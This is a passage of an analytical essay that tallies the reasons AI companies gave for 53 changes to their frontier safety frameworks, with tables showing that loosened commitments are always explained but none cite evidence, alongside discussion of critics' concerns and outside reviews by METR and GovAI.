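Anthropic's October 2024 note on where it had fallen short of its own policy is still the closest thing to a published compliance review. A company that published a similar note before each revision would give readers much better evidence than any of these laws requires.

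## What the counts show and what they cannot show

Neither the state laws nor the EU Code requires a company to cite evidence when it changes its framework, and the three companies cited none in the logs and release posts where they list their changes. These contain 53 entries, and the companies gave a reason for 38 of them, most often an argument.

| Reason | Tighter | Looser | Both | Unchanged | Unclear | Total | Share |
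|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited evidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Uncited evidence | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 11% |
| Argument | 6 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 36% |
| Clarity or convenience | 0 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 13 | 25% |
| No reason given | 9 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 15 | 28% |
| **Total** | **17** | **13** | **12** | **7** | **4** | **53** | **100%** |

The companies explained all 13 changes that only loosen a commitment, but 8 of the 17 that only tighten one. They cited clarity or convenience for 5 of the 13 loosenings and none of the 17 tightenings. Two of those five count as looser only because they rule out a stricter reading of the old text, so the true difference may be smaller. Still, a reader who sees "clarify" in a change log should check what the old rule required.

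Of the six entries that appeal to unnamed evidence, three refer to research and three to the company's experience running its policy. No company based an entry on an evaluation result, an incident or an expert's advice. The lack of evaluation results is odd, because the companies rely on evaluations to decide how to treat each new model. If OpenAI's planned rewrite lists the Hugging Face breach and the Astra tests as reasons, it will be the first revision to cite an incident or an evaluation result.

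### Recounting under other rules

The totals change if the count includes other documents, lets the lower-ranked of two reasons decide, or rejects very brief arguments:

| Reason | Main count | Other documents included | Lower-ranked reason decides | Stricter about arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited evidence | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncited evidence | 6 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Argument | 19 | 23 | 14 | 14 |
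| Clarity or convenience | 13 | 9 | 20 | 13 |
| No reason given | 15 | 10 | 15 | 20 |

When other documents are included, 11 entries have evidence behind them, whether or not they cite it. Four draw on research, three on experience of running the policy, and two on a general mix of research and experience. The other two draw on feedback from unnamed readers, which is closest to the expert input category. There are still no entries that draw on evaluations or incidents.

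The four entries that cite evidence have fairly weak support. Two rely on the same RAND report about protecting model weights, one on a conceptual paper about persuasion, and one on Anthropic's missed testing deadline.

Seven entries change category if the lower-ranked reason decides. For example, Anthropic defended dropping prespecified tests in October 2024 by writing that its most accurate tests changed frequently, but also that asking its board to approve them in advance was less practical. That entry moves from uncited evidence to convenience. The other six are:

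- Anthropic's changes to its testing interval, to the scope of its security standards and to its promise to define the next level's tests
- OpenAI's new safeguard guidelines and its new way of judging safeguards
- Google DeepMind's "sharpened" thresholds

In the strictest count, the five changes with the thinnest arguments move to "no reason given". These are Anthropic's revised weapons threshold, OpenAI's new list of tracked capabilities and its Research Categories, and Google DeepMind's sharpened thresholds and higher security level.

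In every version of the count, at most 8% of entries cite evidence. The companies also explain every logged change that only loosens a commitment, except that OpenAI's new list, which dropped persuasion, counts as unexplained under the strictest rules. But the most common kind of reason depends on the counting rules. It is argument in the first two counts and clarity or convenience in the third. In the fourth, entries with no reason are the largest group.

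### Small numbers and uneven logs

One author coded all 53 entries alone, so nobody knows how often two careful readers would agree. Recoding a single entry changes a pooled share by about two percentage points, and a share for OpenAI or Google DeepMind by about eight.

The difference between loosenings and tightenings is large enough that a few coding errors would not erase it. If the nine entries with no reason had fallen at random among the 30 that only tighten or only loosen, the chance of all nine being tightenings would be about 1 in 590. Three of the nine come from one sentence about new powers for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. If they count as one entry, the chance is about 1 in 184.

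However, this calculation covers only the changes that companies chose to list. Comparisons of the old and new texts show at least five loosened commitments that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not list. GovAI describes another that is missing from Anthropic's log. The first version of Anthropic's policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened this exception to cover cases where another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

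The companies explain all 13 loosenings listed in their change logs, but the logs omit six others. If those six are counted as unexplained, 6 of 19 loosenings and 9 of 17 tightenings have no explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Comparing the companies is even harder. Anthropic gave no reason for 31% of its entries, OpenAI for 17% and Google DeepMind for 33%. OpenAI's figure comes from one large revision, while Anthropic's includes many small ones. The fairest match for OpenAI's list is Anthropic's list from October 2024, because both cover a framework's first major revision and are about the same length. Anthropic left 1 of 11 entries unexplained in that list, and OpenAI left 2 of 12. OpenAI's share of unexplained entries is therefore no longer lower than Anthropic's when similar revisions are compared, though a difference of one entry means little.

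Anthropic could also have improved its score by recording less. Combining the three changes about the Trust and leaving out "minor terminology changes" would have lowered its share of unexplained entries from 31% to 23% without telling readers anything more. Google DeepMind explained all three changes it listed for version 2.0, but that list was short partly because it omitted several others.

Counting each of the 12 revisions once, by its highest-ranked reason, reduces the effect of uneven logs. That reason is cited evidence for none of the revisions, uncited evidence for four, argument for five, and clarity or convenience for one. Anthropic gave no reason in its log for the other two.

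### Does a change need cited evidence?

Critics worry that a company will relax a rule just when it starts to matter. A commitment made in advance is most useful when a release is close and everyone wants to go ahead. thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, he expected the company to modify the threshold or find some other way to ignore the event.

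He did not oppose every loosening, arguing that if companies could never relax a rule, they could never write strict ones. But he wanted a much higher standard for changes, especially when an event is pending, and thought companies should sometimes accept real disadvantages to keep a rule they have come to think is foolish. He also credited Anthropic and OpenAI with what seemed to be good recent decisions about which models to release.

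Six of the 25 entries that loosen a commitment at least in part fit the critics' account well, and all six are Anthropic's. Three relaxed or replaced testing rules that the company had just broken or arguably broken. One excluded more insiders from a security standard eight days before Anthropic first announced that it was applying that standard. Another narrowed the automated research threshold a week before the coverage date for models that METR thinks may have crossed it.

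The sixth is the revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's models may give significant help with such weapons without meeting the new test, which is whether they can "functionally substitute" for experts. thezvi thought replacing scarce experts was a reasonable main scenario, but worried about looking only at that path. In the policy, Anthropic calls a shortage of expertise the "primary barrier" to developing such weapons. This is an empirical claim, so the company could have cited a study or a biosecurity expert in the log.

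Critics can identify these six entries partly because Anthropic published its lapses and gave METR access to its data. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have similar cases that outsiders cannot see.

OpenAI said it dropped the "medium" level because that level had played no operational part in its work. Yet Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a medium risk. Both statements could be true if that limit had never come close to preventing a release.

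Defenders can reply that frameworks mostly concern harms that have not happened. Anthropic writes in its policy that it cannot yet say in great detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be needed. Nobody can measure how well a security standard prevents catastrophes by waiting for someone to steal a dangerous model. This defence applies to about 12 of the 19 arguments, those about which dangers to cover or how to guard against them at each threshold. The other seven concern the companies' own procedures, such as OpenAI's safety drills, and a company could report how well those had worked.

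Some evidence is too sensitive to publish. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's study of the company's research speed. But METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. A company could make a similar disclosure in one sentence of a change log. Confidentiality may explain the missing evidence, but no company said in any of the 53 entries that it was withholding evidence for the change.

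Anthropic has also reported results on sensitive subjects elsewhere. In October 2026 it described a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of model weights, which could help reveal tampering by a sophisticated attacker. While developing the prototype, the company began signing all text its models produce internally, and it reported that this had already caught one rare, harmless error.

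Rewording a sentence requires no experiment. This reasoning applies fully to the seven entries that left a commitment unchanged, such as Google DeepMind's glossary. It applies less well to the 13 entries with changes justified by clarity or convenience, because seven of those 13 loosened something.

According to GovAI, Anthropic draws the opposite conclusion from the critics about incentives. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Milder consequences might therefore lead to more honest reports. In November 2026, nine months after removing the most severe consequences, Anthropic announced that it had met its automated research threshold. This fits the argument, although AI progress had also become much faster.

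GovAI's analysts also thought that if Anthropic had kept its promise to pause but relied on the escape clause, it would have been tempted to argue that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot. This was one reason they preferred that Anthropic drop the promise openly. But they note that Anthropic did not explain in the policy why version 3.0 also removed radiological and nuclear risks.

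The lack of citations is weak evidence of bad faith, because the companies also cite nothing when they tighten their commitments. It is a more serious problem for the six entries above, where Anthropic had an interest in the change and probably had facts that could have supported it. It would be sensible to require evidence when a company relaxes a commitment that it has broken or that may soon restrict one of its models, but not when it adds a glossary.

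### Fuller reasons and outside reviews

Companies explain some changes more fully in other documents, and a recount that includes those documents cuts the number of unexplained entries from 15 to 10. The recount omits the section on policy changes in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. That section's headings appear to cover about ten of the 14 entries logged since the February rewrite. Even if Anthropic cited evidence for all ten, the pooled total would rise only to 14 of 53, or 26%.

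One sceptic of the Risk Reports, thezvi, came to see their value when he found that Anthropic was revealing a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that it did not have to disclose. He also noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the August report, and thought it should do so next time. Readers cannot tell from the log when Anthropic expected the Trust to use this power.

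A longer explanation may still be poorly supported. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's case that its models of February 2026 posed a very low catastrophic risk from automated research. METR used non-public material as well as the report, and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Anthropic later corrected a different part of the same report. According to The Next Web, the company had not considered the platforms it uses to collect human feedback as a source of risk. It now rates the risk from its February models as low instead of very low. Publishing the reasoning made both corrections easier for outsiders to follow, which is a good argument for publishing the reasoning behind policy changes too.

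METR and GovAI give their verdicts in words, not scores, and METR's reviews assess conclusions about risk, not reasons for changing a rule. Grading revisions reliably would require at least two coders and a full comparison of the old and new texts for each revision. Grades based only on the logs would reward companies for leaving changes out of them.

### One entry rewritten with its evidence

Anthropic's October 2024 entry on its testing interval is a good candidate for rewriting because the company published the relevant facts on the same day. The original has 42 words. With the facts from the updates page of Anthropic, it could read:

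> We now require a full round of tests after a 4× increase in effective compute or six months of post-training improvements. The second limit used to be three months, so this change loosens the policy. We finished our latest round three days late under the old limit, but the extra days let our teams improve elicitation, which made the tests better. Some of our evaluations lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N and chain-of-thought prompting, although we think the risk of a serious underestimate is low. We want to avoid rushed testing in future. The full review is in "Learning from Experience" on our updates page.

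The new version is just over 100 words long and would count as cited evidence. It also makes the remaining gap easier to see, because the updates page does not compare test results from before and after the extra three days. With that comparison, readers could judge how much the extra time improved the tests and whether the improvement justified a longer interval.
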